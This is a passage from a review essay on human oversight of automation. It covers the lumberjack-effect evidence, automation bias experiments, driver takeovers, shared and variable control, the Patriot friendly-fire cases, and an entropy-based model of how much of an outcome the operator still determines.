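| Workload as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |

All five averages are in the direction that the lumberjack effect predicts, but some are less certain than others. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which is defensible because they had predicted the direction beforehand. Two-tailed tests would double the p-values, and only the benefit in routine performance would stay below 0.05. Results also varied between experiments. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by Endsley and Kaber, awareness and workload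 both mostly rose with automation. In an experiment by Li, Wickens and colleagues with a simulated robotic arm, both fell with every increase in automation (tau = −1).

The most influential finding is that people's performance after a breakdown drops sharply when automation helps to choose an action rather than only gathering and interpreting information. For the driver behind the stopped bus, this is the difference between software that decides to wait and a display that identifies a school bus. In the six experiments that compared the two kinds of automation, the average tau for performance after a breakdown was −0.90, far worse than the overall −0.34. A plausible explanation is that someone who still has to choose must keep the reasons for the choice in mind.

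But the boundary rests on much less evidence than it seems to. Judging by the published values for each experiment, only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, with taus of −0.82 and −1, and the same three researchers ran both. The meta-analysis also found no degree of automation without a drawback. It concluded that each further step seems to improve routine performance but somewhat increase the risk after a failure, and it rejected the simple advice that a medium level is best.

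### Nuclear operators in a realistic simulator

In 14 of the 18 experiments, the participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that results from tasks a student can learn in a few hours may not apply to a control room. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning had spent two decades on simulator studies of complex plants, where models from the laboratory had predicted performance poorly. They picked out the experiments with other participants and compared them with studies of nuclear plant procedures. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, give these values of tau:

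| Participants | Routine performance | After a failure | Workload | Awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel on an unfamiliar drone task | −0.82 | – | – | 0 |
| Military personnel in futuristic scenarios | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots | +1 | – | – | – |
| Nuclear procedures, first experiment | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nuclear procedures, second experiment | 0 | – | 0 | +1 |

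This looks very different from the trade-off found in the laboratory. But only one of the four older experiments, the one with air traffic controllers, has a value for performance after a failure. Most of the evidence needed to confirm or refute the lumberjack effect in professionals is missing, so the argument depends heavily on the nuclear studies.

In the first nuclear experiment, people worked through plant procedures on paper or with software that took over some of the steps. Automation made routine work more efficient (F(2,10) = 6.80, p < 0.014), but the experiment found no effect on performance after failures, awareness or workload. A table in the 2018 presentation lists the participants as licensed operators. According to another slide, however, most were engineers, they worked alone instead of in crews, and they were not required to use the software. The statistics suggest there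 were about six participants, so the experiment could have missed all but very large effects.

The second experiment, the stronger of the two, took place in a full-scale simulator at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. Licensed operators worked with four degrees of procedure automation, and more automation made no detectable difference to how quickly or how well they handled the plant. Their awareness scores rose with automation (F(3,63) = 2.68, p = 0.05), whereas the lumberjack effect predicts a fall.

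When Jamieson and Skraaning published this experiment in 2019, they concluded that the lumberjack model had little to offer designers of complex systems. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied with five objections:

- The automation never failed. What failed was a valve in the plant, and the software was still there to help. Better help with a stuck valve could easily improve performance.
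- The awareness test asked operators which measurements were important, not what the values were. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
- The operators' own ratings of out-of-the-loop problems did follow the predicted pattern.
- With eight crews, the experiment may have been too small to detect a real loss.
- It had no measure of routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures.

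The objection about the valve seems decisive for this experiment, because the lumberjack effect concerns people who lose support they had come to depend on, and these operators kept theirs. The small sample is also a serious problem. With eight crews, a comparison of two conditions has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is larger than about 1.2 standard deviations, so finding no effect on performance is weak evidence that there was none.

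The operators' ratings are harder to assess. The effect was clear (F(3,63) = 5.12), and Jamieson and Skraaning marked it in their slides as support for the lumberjack model, but they later gave it less weight than the performance data. People can feel out of the loop without performing worse, or perform worse without noticing, so neither measure can replace the other. The earlier table has a zero for routine performance in this experiment, but according to the 2019 article, as Wickens and colleagues quote it, the study did not measure routine performance.

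Another Halden study, from 2009, is closer to the situation in dispute. Automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half of full reactor power, and operators stepped in when something failed. The researchers searched performance data, logs, videos and interviews for signs that operators had fallen out of the loop. They found 17 probable cases, and 127 in which operators seemed to be in the loop. After experts had examined the 17, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent. This is evidence against a large effect. But the experiment varied displays, staffing and scenario complexity and did not compare high automation with low, so it can't show whether operators would have done better with more work to do themselves.

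In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered the five objections, upheld their sceptical conclusion and still cautioned designers about the lack of evidence from complex work. The dispute then moved to what counts as an automation failure. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) argues that definitions can be too narrow as well as too broad, and reviews three aviation events that challenge a narrow definition.

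The choice of definition affects which accidents count. Counting only breakdowns of the automation excludes the valve, but also many accidents in which the automation did what its designers had programmed. MCAS, for example, carried out its program correctly on false data. A broad definition includes such cases, but it also groups together situations that may affect people quite differently. A pilot whose autopilot switches itself off at least knows that it is off, while a pilot whose system is still running but acting wrongly first has to discover that something is wrong.

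Wickens and colleagues admit that the lack of professionals was an obvious drawback of their meta-analysis, and they leave open whether it applies to real workplaces. That caution seems right. Students in a laboratory lose a tool they have just learned to use, and they usually work alone with little other knowledge to fall back on. Licensed operators have colleagues, procedures, alarms and years of experience with the plant, which could protect them when automation fails. But simulator sessions also can't test the effects that take longest to develop, and studying operators who train regularly reveals little about what happens to people who have only ever monitored.

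### How quickly drivers take over

Car drivers get much less training than nuclear operators, and researchers have timed far more often how quickly they take over from automation. Partial automation requires the driver to keep watching the road, while conditional automation lets the driver do something else but requires them to take over when the car asks. De Winter and colleagues cite a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and others of 129 experiments, in which drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to regain control. Averages in individual experiments ranged from under one second to almost 20.

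At 110 kilometres per hour, a car travels more than 80 metres in 2.7 seconds. If designers gave drivers only that long to take over, many would have too little time, because 2.7 seconds is an average and some drivers are slower. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took longer when they were holding a device or looking at another task, and less time when the situation was urgent or they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. The effect of a previous takeover suggests that drivers take longer on ordinary journeys than in the laboratory, since they may not have had to take over for months.

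Takeover time is also usually measured only until the driver first steers, brakes or grips the wheel, so it doesn't measure whether the driver has understood the scene. The Air France co-pilot took control almost at once but then did the wrong thing.

It is less clear how far drivers' attention drifts before the car needs them. Vasta and Biondi (2025) set out to combine the studies on this in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* because their findings conflict. Some studies found that partial automation produced an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some also found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the system was on. A driver who looks at a phone may be just as busy as one who watches the traffic, so workload alone does not show whether a driver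 is paying attention to the road.

### Practice and keeping a part of the task

The 1958 experiment suggests that some of the loss of unpractised skills shows up in the first minutes after a long break, which are the minutes that matter in an emergency. Regular practice should reduce this loss. If people forget procedures sooner than steering, rehearsing rare procedures may be a better use of the time than routine manual driving or flying. But it is hard to say how much practice is enough, because direct evidence on deskilling is lacking.

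Practice can also include failures of the automation. Earlier work had found that experiencing a first failure during training changes how people deal with automation, but none of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis included such training. The losses in those experiments may therefore be larger than they would be for people who have already seen the automation fail. Simulators suit this training because deliberately causing failures on the road or in the air would be dangerous.

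Another remedy is to leave people a part of the task that keeps them involved. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared manual control with partial and full automation in a simulated pilot's task. Under partial automation, the computer located and identified the target, and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. This is consistent with the meta-analysis's proposed boundary between interpreting information and choosing an action.

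Advocates of this kind of remedy could be more open about its drawback. The pilot stays alert because he still makes the high-risk decision, so autonomy has not relieved him of it. With a robot that rarely needs help, people would have to make dangerous decisions every day to prepare for one that may come once a year. That is worthwhile only if they make the everyday decisions about as well as the machine does.

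### Sharing control

Shared control is meant to keep people involved without making them do everything. In the version that de Winter and colleagues discuss, the driver and the automation both act on the steering wheel. The software applies a gentle force towards its target path, which the driver can feel and either follow or resist. In traded control, either the person or the machine does the task at any one moment. A warning light is neither shared nor traded control, because it alerts the driver but doesn't act on the steering.

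With shared steering, a driver never has to go from not steering to full control, because his hands are already on the wheel and he can feel a mistake as it begins. But he gets little rest, and earlier research found only small improvements over manual driving. Defenders of shared steering say it is meant to help people catch the machine's errors, not to improve ordinary driving.

In one paper, one co-author argues that shared steering solves the problems of automation, while another argues that traded control is the more promising way to make roads safer. They agree that traded control works better in simple surroundings and shared control in moderately complex ones. Their judgement grew out of ten years of classroom debates, but few experiments have compared the two directly. It also makes sense that a person adds little on an empty motorway, where the machine rarely errs, and more where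 it sometimes does.

### Letting control move back and forth

Variable autonomy is a form of traded control in which a robot can change its level of autonomy during a task. It is attractive for disaster work, where operating a robot without any automation is also a burden. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, plant workers with brief training steered robots by hand for hours in protective suits while their radiation alarms went off. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) reports that the robots had some autonomous abilities, but the people in charge did not trust these abilities enough to use them.

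Designers have several choices about who or what may trigger a switch:

- The operator alone decides, for example by pressing a button.
- Either the operator or the robot's software can start a switch.
- The machine overrides the person in an emergency, as automatic braking does.
- The stage of the task or the place decides, such as a motorway exit.
- Signs of the person's condition decide, for example when a camera detects that a driver is distracted.

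Whoever or whatever switches control between the person and the machine must first detect that a switch is needed. An operator who has stopped paying attention is poorly placed to notice, which is a reason not to rely on the operator alone. But software that can't detect its own mistake won't hand over control either, and a car that returns control because the driver is distracted gives it to someone who isn't ready to take it.

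Chiou and colleagues tested the first two arrangements with robots that an operator could steer with a joypad or send to a point on a map. Operators who could switch between these modes navigated better than those confined to one. They switched in response to the context as well as to drops in performance, and tended to return to the mode they preferred, perhaps because they distrusted the software or just liked being in control.

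The researchers then added software that monitored the robot's progress, compared it with expert knowledge of the task, and could switch modes itself. In a simulated arena, the robot navigated better than when only the operator could switch modes. Operators also did better at a second task, mentally rotating three-dimensional objects, and had a lower workload. This relief is useful because someone busy with another task no longer has to keep checking whether the robot needs a different mode.

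In the experiment with a real robot, the software had too little information about the context and sometimes competed with the operator for control. The first problem could lead to the second. If an operator slows down to look at a possible victim, software that judges progress by movement could wrongly treat this as a problem and take over, and the operator would have to take control back. An operator who expects such interruptions has to supervise the switching as well as the robot. Letting either the operator or the software overrule the other would end the competition, but the other could not reverse a wrong switch, and in an emergency there may be no time to find out which of them has misread the situation.

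## How operators come to defer to the machine

An operator can also lose a decision without any struggle over the controls, if she has the authority to overrule the machine but doesn't use it. Suppose a delivery drone's software recommends landing in a field, and the supervisor presses "accept". She may have done so because she knows the software is right more often than she is. She may have accepted without looking at the camera image, which shows people crossing the field. Or she may have looked and agreed, but still feel that the software made the decision.

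An operator may have good reasons to trust the machine, may fail to check the evidence, or may feel that the choice belonged to the software. These are easy to confuse because all three end with the same button press. Following a better judge can be sensible, but when the operator fails to check, nobody is left to catch the machine's mistakes. Feeling that the choice belonged to the software may not change what she does at all. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking the evidence oneself. The term doesn't cover an operator who has good reasons to trust the machine.

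### Missed events and wrong instructions

The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier and their colleague Mark Burdick of NASA ran the best-known experiments on automation bias. They distinguish two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not report it. In an error of commission, a person follows the aid's wrong instruction without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it.

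*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The researchers warned this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and the map never were.

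There were 100 events. The aid was right about 88 of them, gave no announcement for six, and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The results below follow from the published averages:

| Events handled correctly, on average | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events where the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events where the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
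| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed far more of the unannounced events than students without it, and they followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions. Only one student followed none, and almost a quarter followed all six. The students with the aid still did better overall because it helped them with so many ordinary events. They did not find the task any easier, and their joystick control was no better, so there is no sign that they used the attention they saved on something else.

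Students might follow a wrong instruction because they see the gauge but trust the computer more, or because they never look at the gauge. To find out which, Skitka gave people written scenarios about an aircraft, a car and a nuclear plant, with the computer's advice and the gauge readings side by side. Participants showed no general preference for the computer and tended to follow whichever source was more reliable. She concluded that people fail to look at the gauge. This is plausible, but the scenarios also removed the time pressure and competing tasks, which could explain part of the difference.

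People in the nuclear scenario also tended to side with whichever source recommended shutting down the reactor, especially when doing nothing could endanger the public. Automated aids usually recommend action, so a preference for action could sometimes be mistaken for trust in the machine.

Skitka tested whether a partner or a reminder would help people catch an automated aid's mistakes, using 144 students who worked alone or in pairs. Neither a partner nor the word "Verify" beside each instruction made a detectable difference, though the partners also had multiplication problems to solve. Students who had the two kinds of error explained to them beforehand followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. The explanation did not reduce errors of omission, which occur when the aid misses an event and so, unlike a wrong instruction, gives people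 no occasion to check.

Professional pilots make such errors too. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes pilots who shut down an engine because of a false fire alert. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports that airline pilots in a simulator were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. After an accident, an operator may therefore sincerely believe that he checked the instruments when he did not.

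### What accountability changes

Skitka's students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. They reported this feeling after the task, so it could be a rationalisation of what they had done. A better test is to hold people accountable for their performance and see whether they check more.

In a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students who had to justify their strategies and outcomes made fewer errors of omission and commission and performed better overall, according to Cummings (2006) in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*. Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect when they imposed accountability on airline pilots, but pilots who felt accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports the same association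 in two simulator experiments, one with students and one with commercial pilots. Conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more, so this association doesn't show that an employer can produce careful checking by demanding it.

In another experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified friends and enemies in simulated combat. Students whose aid was right 60 percent of the time made more mistakes than those whose aid was right 80 percent of the time, but not when they were accountable for their performance. Lerner (2003) reviewed research on accountability and found that it can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. Accountability could easily make automation bias worse if a company only questions operators who overrule the machine, because agreeing with the machine would then be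 safer for operators.

Accountability may well be worth having, but even where it works, it does so by making a person answer more fully for the choice, which adds to one part of the decision burden.

### Checking after a robot

The students in Skitka's experiments had several tasks at once, but Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, gave 42 students only the task of checking 320 pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracked components and soldering faults. The pictures were blurred except for a small window that the students moved with a mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each picture a student examined and for how long.

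One group of students checked boards for defects alone, while the other believed that a robot arm had already inspected the boards and saw its supposed findings as red marks. The robot only pretended to take photographs, and the researchers had placed the marks themselves. They correctly marked all 72 defects in the first three-quarters of the session, but only 19 of 24 in the last quarter. Of the five unmarked defects, students working alone found 4.23 on average, and those checking after the robot found 3.30.

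The researchers had expected the second group to put in less effort, but it examined about as much of each picture and took about as long. Both groups said they had worked hard and felt responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues think the students with the robot were looking without paying full attention. That would explain the result, but they had no direct measure of attention, and their comparisons of area and time left out the last quarter, where the robot missed defects. The result for missed defects is also not very secure. The test statistic (Z = −1.83) gives a p-value of about 0.07 in a two-tailed test, and falls below 0.05 only in a one-tailed test, which they could use because they had predicted the direction.

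If the finding holds up, feeling responsible for a task does not guarantee that people will check the robot's work carefully. These students accepted that the job was theirs and still caught fewer of the robot's mistakes.

The students may nevertheless have been right to rely on the robot. People working alone found 77 of the 96 defects, or about 80 percent. The robot marked 91, and the students who checked its work found another 3.3, for a total of about 94 if they left its correct marks in place. They missed about one defect because they were less attentive, but with the robot they still found about 17 more than people working alone. The missed defect would matter more in a product such as a pacemaker.

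Research on pairs of human inspectors suggests that people will check better machines less carefully. According to *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, people are more likely to put in less effort when they inspect after a partner who performs well, and can even work harder after a poor one. Hiding the robot's marks until the person has finished looking could help by keeping the two inspections independent, but the person would then have to do the whole job again.

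### An overseer with one option

Some systems disable the options that their software classifies as unsafe, instead of only giving advice. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects the operator's sense of responsibility, using data from 274 people who had overseen a simulated delivery drone in ten critical situations.

In each situation, the participant watched a 40-second video from the drone together with its sensor readings. After 30 seconds, a sound signalled a problem, such as strong wind, a broken propeller or an obstacle. Ten seconds later, the video disappeared and six actions appeared: fly higher, lower, left or right, land at once, or land at a particular place. The participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on which of four groups the participant was in, the software let them choose from all six actions, four, two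 or only one, and greyed out the others.

In each of the first nine situations, only one action could save the drone. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that every participant would experience at least one. The researchers then asked participants how far they agreed that they were responsible for the crash.

People with one option felt much less responsible than those in the other three groups (H = 98.87, p < 0.001). They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and understood it less. People with two options felt about as responsible as people with six. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ between groups. Faas and colleagues report in their abstract that ratings of the software's responsibility did not differ either, but their results include a difference between the one-option and six-option groups.

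The group with one option was also the only one that decided more accurately, and it decided faster. The gain in accuracy follows from the experiment's design, because in the nine situations that counted, the software had disabled every wrong action. These people could fail only by rejecting the right action or running out of time. Their score shows what perfect software can do, but it provides very little evidence about human judgement.

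More surprisingly, people with two options did no better than people with six. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), a fuller account of the same experiment, suggests why. The researchers kept the wrong actions that people in an earlier study had picked most often, so the software removed mistakes that few people would have made and left the most tempting one. A system that removed the tempting mistake might improve accuracy while still leaving a real choice, but the experiment did not test this.

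A company may want a human overseer both to prevent crashes and to take responsibility for what happens. Disabling all but one option helps prevent crashes but undermines the overseer's responsibility. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove useless options as long as a meaningful choice remains. They also warn against pseudo-choices, in which the person formally has an alternative that could never work. Their participants could always reject every action, for instance, but did so in fewer than 2 percent of decisions.

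Participants with one option got some relief, rating the task less demanding than those with four or six options did. But they also felt less autonomous and found the work less meaningful, and these differences grew over the ten rounds. A real overseer would do the job for months, so the effect on motivation could matter more than it did in a 40-minute experiment.

Faas and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were novices and that nothing real was at stake. They also asked participants about responsibility only once, after a crash that nobody could have prevented, so those with one option were right to feel little responsibility for it. The others may have blamed themselves because they thought another button would have saved the drone. The study shows that having alternatives makes people feel responsible, even when the alternatives are worthless, but it doesn't show that people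 who feel less responsible then act less carefully.

### Less control, fewer risks?

In three experiments with students, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, found some evidence that people who feel less in control become more cautious. The students played a game in which each pump of a balloon earns a little money, but the player loses it all if the balloon bursts.

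In the first experiment, players averaged 17.0 pumps on unburst balloons when they pumped by hand and 14.8 when the computer pumped until they stopped it. Automation made them more cautious, but it also made hesitating risky. An automatic pump keeps going while a player pauses to think, which is a good reason to stop it early, whereas a player pumping by hand takes no extra risk by pausing. Chen and Zhang did not measure players' sense of control in this experiment.

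Chen and Zhang did measure players' sense of control in the second experiment, which is the main test of the idea. The computer did all the pumping, and they varied only how it began. At one extreme the player chose the key and the moment, and at the other the computer started by itself. Players' average rating of their control fell from 5.12 to 3.77 on a seven-point scale as automation increased. The number of pumps fell too, from 21.7 when the player chose only the moment to 20.5 when the computer started by itself. Based on their statistical analysis, Chen and Zhang attribute the whole effect on risk-taking to the loss of control. But the effect is about one pump, and players rated their control after each balloon, so the outcome of the round may have influenced the rating.

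The third experiment varied how often the computer warned players about a burst. With more reliable warnings, players felt more in control and pumped 37.4 times instead of 32.5. Chen and Zhang count this as taking more risk. But the warning came when the balloon was at about half its capacity, so a player who had learned this could safely keep pumping for a while. At least some of the extra pumping was probably good use of information.

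In all three experiments, the players could lose only their own winnings. People may become more cautious with their own money when a machine takes over, yet care less about harm to others.

### The moral buffer

In a 2006 paper, Mary "Missy" Cummings argues that a computer interface can become a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves ethically from what they do. She is mainly concerned with weapons and medical systems.

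Part of her argument is about distance. She cites the military psychologist Dave Grossman, who reports that soldiers have often refused to kill in hand-to-hand combat but almost never refuse to fire from far away. She also cites Stanley Milgram's experiments from the 1960s, in which an experimenter told people to give someone what they believed were electric shocks. By her account, 70 percent refused when they could see the victim and 35 percent when the victim was in a remote place. An operator can redirect some missiles on a screen from 1,000 miles away, much farther from the victims than Milgram's participants were.

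People also tend to treat computers as agents, so they can hand over some of the blame as well as the work. In interviews she cites, 29 computer science students held computers at least partly responsible for errors. Her most troubling example is APACHE, hospital software that estimates when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant staff to consult it, but she fears that overworked staff could come to feel that the computer had decided to end life support. She also objects to a missile-strike planning tool that used a cheerful cartoon dog as its help feature.

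Cummings did not test the moral buffer, and the studies she draws on test parts of it under other conditions. Milgram varied the distance to the victim, but a human gave the orders. Soldiers who fire from far away are usually also safer, which could itself make them readier to shoot. The interviews show that people assign some responsibility to computers, but not that they then harm others more readily. Cummings also overstates one of Skitka's results when she writes that 39 of 40 students "almost always" followed wrong instructions, since the students followed about two-thirds of them on average.

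Faas and colleagues' drone experiment comes closest to testing the moral buffer, because it shows that an interface can reduce how responsible people feel. But the interface did this by removing alternatives rather than adding distance, and there was nobody to harm. A direct test would give everyone the same information and options, vary only how remote the victims seemed, and measure whether remoteness led people to approve more harm. Until someone runs one, the moral buffer remains a hypothesis, though a reasonable one that weapons designers should take seriously. Some distance may even be useful, since Cummings accepts that police officers and doctors need it to do their jobs.

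### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Cummings describes the system as management by exception, in which the computer carries out its solution unless the operator vetoes it, which is step six on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Operators had ten seconds to veto, their displays were confusing and often incorrect, and they lacked training for such a complex system.

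The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado reported in 2004 that the Patriot software had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. To the Patriot crew, it therefore looked like an attack on their own position. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically but got no valid reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The battery was also still waiting for some of its communications equipment, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had.

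The crew had about a minute to decide, according to the board. This is longer than Cummings's ten seconds, though the two figures may cover different stages of an engagement. The board thought the criteria for classifying something as an anti-radiation missile were too broad for the threat in Iraq. It also found that the army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

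The Patriot crew's deference differs from the automation bias in Skitka's experiments. Her students ignored gauges that were always right and directly in front of them, whereas the crew did make a check, which wrongly supported the computer. They had few other sources to consult and believed that they might die if they waited. Their deference looks more like trust in a system that their superiors had told them to trust. That trust was dangerous because of earlier mistakes by the people who set the criteria, designed the training and put the battery into action without its full equipment.

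A crew can also go wrong by misreading a machine that is working correctly. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone on board. The crew thought the aircraft was descending towards them when it was climbing away. Cummings reports that investigators found no fault in the software or hardware. But the display did not show how fast the altitude was changing, so the crew had to compare readings and do the arithmetic themselves during a battle. Relying more on the computer's data would have helped them.

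### When it is rational to defer

Critics of the concept of automation bias can reasonably object that a person should follow a machine that is the better judge, and Skitka's data support them up to a point. A student who obeyed the aid every time would have handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, more than the 83.7 that students managed without it. But a student who followed the aid on ordinary events, and handled the events it got wrong as well as unaided students did, would have scored about 95.

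These totals count all mistakes equally. With the aid, students gave about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about six fewer on the others. If each correct response lost did twice as much harm as each one gained prevented, the students would have been better off without the aid.

The case for deferring is clearest when the person and the machine disagree about a yes-or-no question. Let a be the machine's accuracy and b the person's, and suppose that they make their mistakes independently. Then:

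probability that the machine is right = a × (1 − b) / [a × (1 − b) + b × (1 − a)]

If the machine is right 95 percent of the time and the person 80 percent, the machine is right in about 83 percent of their disagreements, so the person should usually give way. If the person can read a gauge that is right 99 percent of the time, the figure falls to 16 percent and the person should overrule the machine. The answer can also depend on how bad each error is, as in the threshold rule for braking. If the machine recommends firing at an aircraft and is 83 percent likely to be right, the person should still hold fire if wrongly firing is more than about five times as bad as wrongly holding fire.

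Operators need to know how accurate a system is in the situation at hand, which can be very different from its average accuracy. A US Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that there had been about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy ballistic missile in the Iraq campaign. At that ratio, a system that detected every missile and correctly classified 99.975 percent of friendly flights would still misclassify one friendly flight for every missile, so half of its alarms would be false. A crew that knew only the 99.975 percent figure would trust an alarm far too much.

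Operators can't work out how far to trust a machine if nobody has told them where it is weak. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends qualification standards for users' understanding of a system, because misunderstanding contributes significantly to harm. Good confidence estimates would also help, as they did in Nguyen and colleagues' doorway experiment. Neither is much use to an operator who has no time to think about them, so in that case the machine's designers or commanders have to decide beforehand how far to trust it.

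Deferring can also be rational for the operator and still defeat the purpose of having one. If the operator always accepts the machine's answer, all of the machine's mistakes get through, as if nobody were there. An employer who knows that operators will defer should not count them as a safeguard when deciding whether the machine is safe enough to use.

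## How much of the outcome the operator still determines

An operator's influence on what a robot does ranges from none, if the operator accepts every recommendation, to a great deal, if the operator disregards the robot and decides alone. Most operators are somewhere in between. Douer and Meyer (2018) propose a way to calculate an operator's place in this range in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. They measure causal responsibility, the share of an outcome that the operator's own choices determine. This can differ from the duties an employer assigns and from how responsible the operator feels, which Faas and colleagues measured in people overseeing drones.

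### Influence as unpredictability

The measure depends on how well you can predict the outcome from everything the machine observed and recommended. If you can predict it perfectly, the operator added nothing, and if the machine's observations and recommendations don't help you predict it at all, the operator determined all of it.

Entropy is a measure of unpredictability, in units called bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. A coin that lands heads 95 percent of the time has only 0.29 bits, because you would nearly always be right if you guessed heads, and a coin with two heads has none. For something that can turn out in several ways, each with a probability p:

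H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Douer and Meyer define the operator's share as:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

- Z is the action that the person and the machine together end up carrying out.
- Y₁ to Yₘ are the machine's readings of m measurable features of its surroundings, such as the speed or temperature of an object.
- Yₐ is the machine's analysis of these readings, a list of probabilities for the possible states of the surroundings.
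- Yₛ is the action that the machine selects.
- H(Z) is the entropy of the action when you know nothing about the machine's part in it.
- H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) is the entropy that remains, on average, once you know everything to the right of the bar.

The model assumes that only the person can cause the remaining unpredictability, so it attributes all of it to the person. When the machine only makes a recommendation Y and the person's choice X always takes effect, the formula reduces to H(X | Y) / H(X). (Two of the later papers expand the top line as H(X,Y) − H(X), which is a slip. The original has the correct version, H(X,Y) − H(Y).)

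Suppose a robot recommends "go" and "stop" equally often, and the operator reverses 5 percent of the recommendations of each kind. In 1,000 decisions, she accepts 475 of the 500 "go" recommendations and reverses 25, and does the same with "stop". The robot still goes 500 times and stops 500 times, so the outcome by itself has an entropy of 1 bit. Someone who knows the recommendation can predict the outcome with 95 percent confidence, which leaves:

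−(0.95 × log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 × log₂ 0.05) ≈ 0.29 bits

The operator's share is 0.29 / 1, or 0.29. Other rates of reversal give these shares:

| Recommendations reversed | Operator's share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 5% | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 25% | 0.81 |
| 50% | 1 |

The operator's share of the outcome is 0 if she always follows the robot's recommendation. It is 1 if she ignores the robot and decides by coin toss, which makes her disagree with it half the time. If she disagrees more often than that, her share falls again, reaching 0 when she reverses every recommendation, because the recommendation then predicts the outcome perfectly.

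The operator with a share of 0.29 changed only one outcome in 20, so the share is not a percentage of decisions. Rare reversals are hard to predict, so they add more to the share than their number would suggest.

### Why a better robot leaves the operator less influence

Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon that detects objects, classifies them as targets or harmless, and fires only if the operator lets it. The operator has some information of her own, for instance from a camera when the weapon relies on radar. In the model, a number called d′ (d-prime) measures how well each of them can tell targets from harmless objects. It is the distance in standard deviations between how the two kinds of object look on average. At a d′ of 0 the two look the same. A judge that favors neither answer is right about 69 percent of the time at a d′ of 1, and about 87 percent at 2.3.

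The calculation assumes an ideal operator who knows how accurate the machine is, weighs each kind of error as its designers do, and combines the two sources of information perfectly. Douer and Meyer prove that, under these assumptions, her share falls as the machine improves and rises as she improves. In their numerical example, her share drops below 20 percent once the machine's d′ is more than double hers, and is close to zero once the machine's d′ is more than triple hers. When the two are equally able, her share is between 40 and 60 percent if both are good and between 60 and 80 percent if both are poor, because a poor machine adds little even to a poor operator's judgment.

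A rational operator overrules the machine only when her own evidence outweighs its recommendation, which happens less often as the machine improves. She still has full authority to stop every shot, but less and less reason to use it. If her employer still holds her accountable for every shot, the machine has not relieved her of that part of the burden, even though she has lost most of her influence over the outcome.

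The operator's share of the outcome can stay high if she and the designers disagree about which errors are worse. With a machine three times as sensitive as she is, her share is below 10 percent when she and the machine require about the same strength of evidence before firing. It rises to between 40 and 50 percent when the evidence they require differs by a factor of more than ten. A machine that raises the alarm at almost anything may be very good at telling objects apart, but its alarms do little to help her decide whether to fire.

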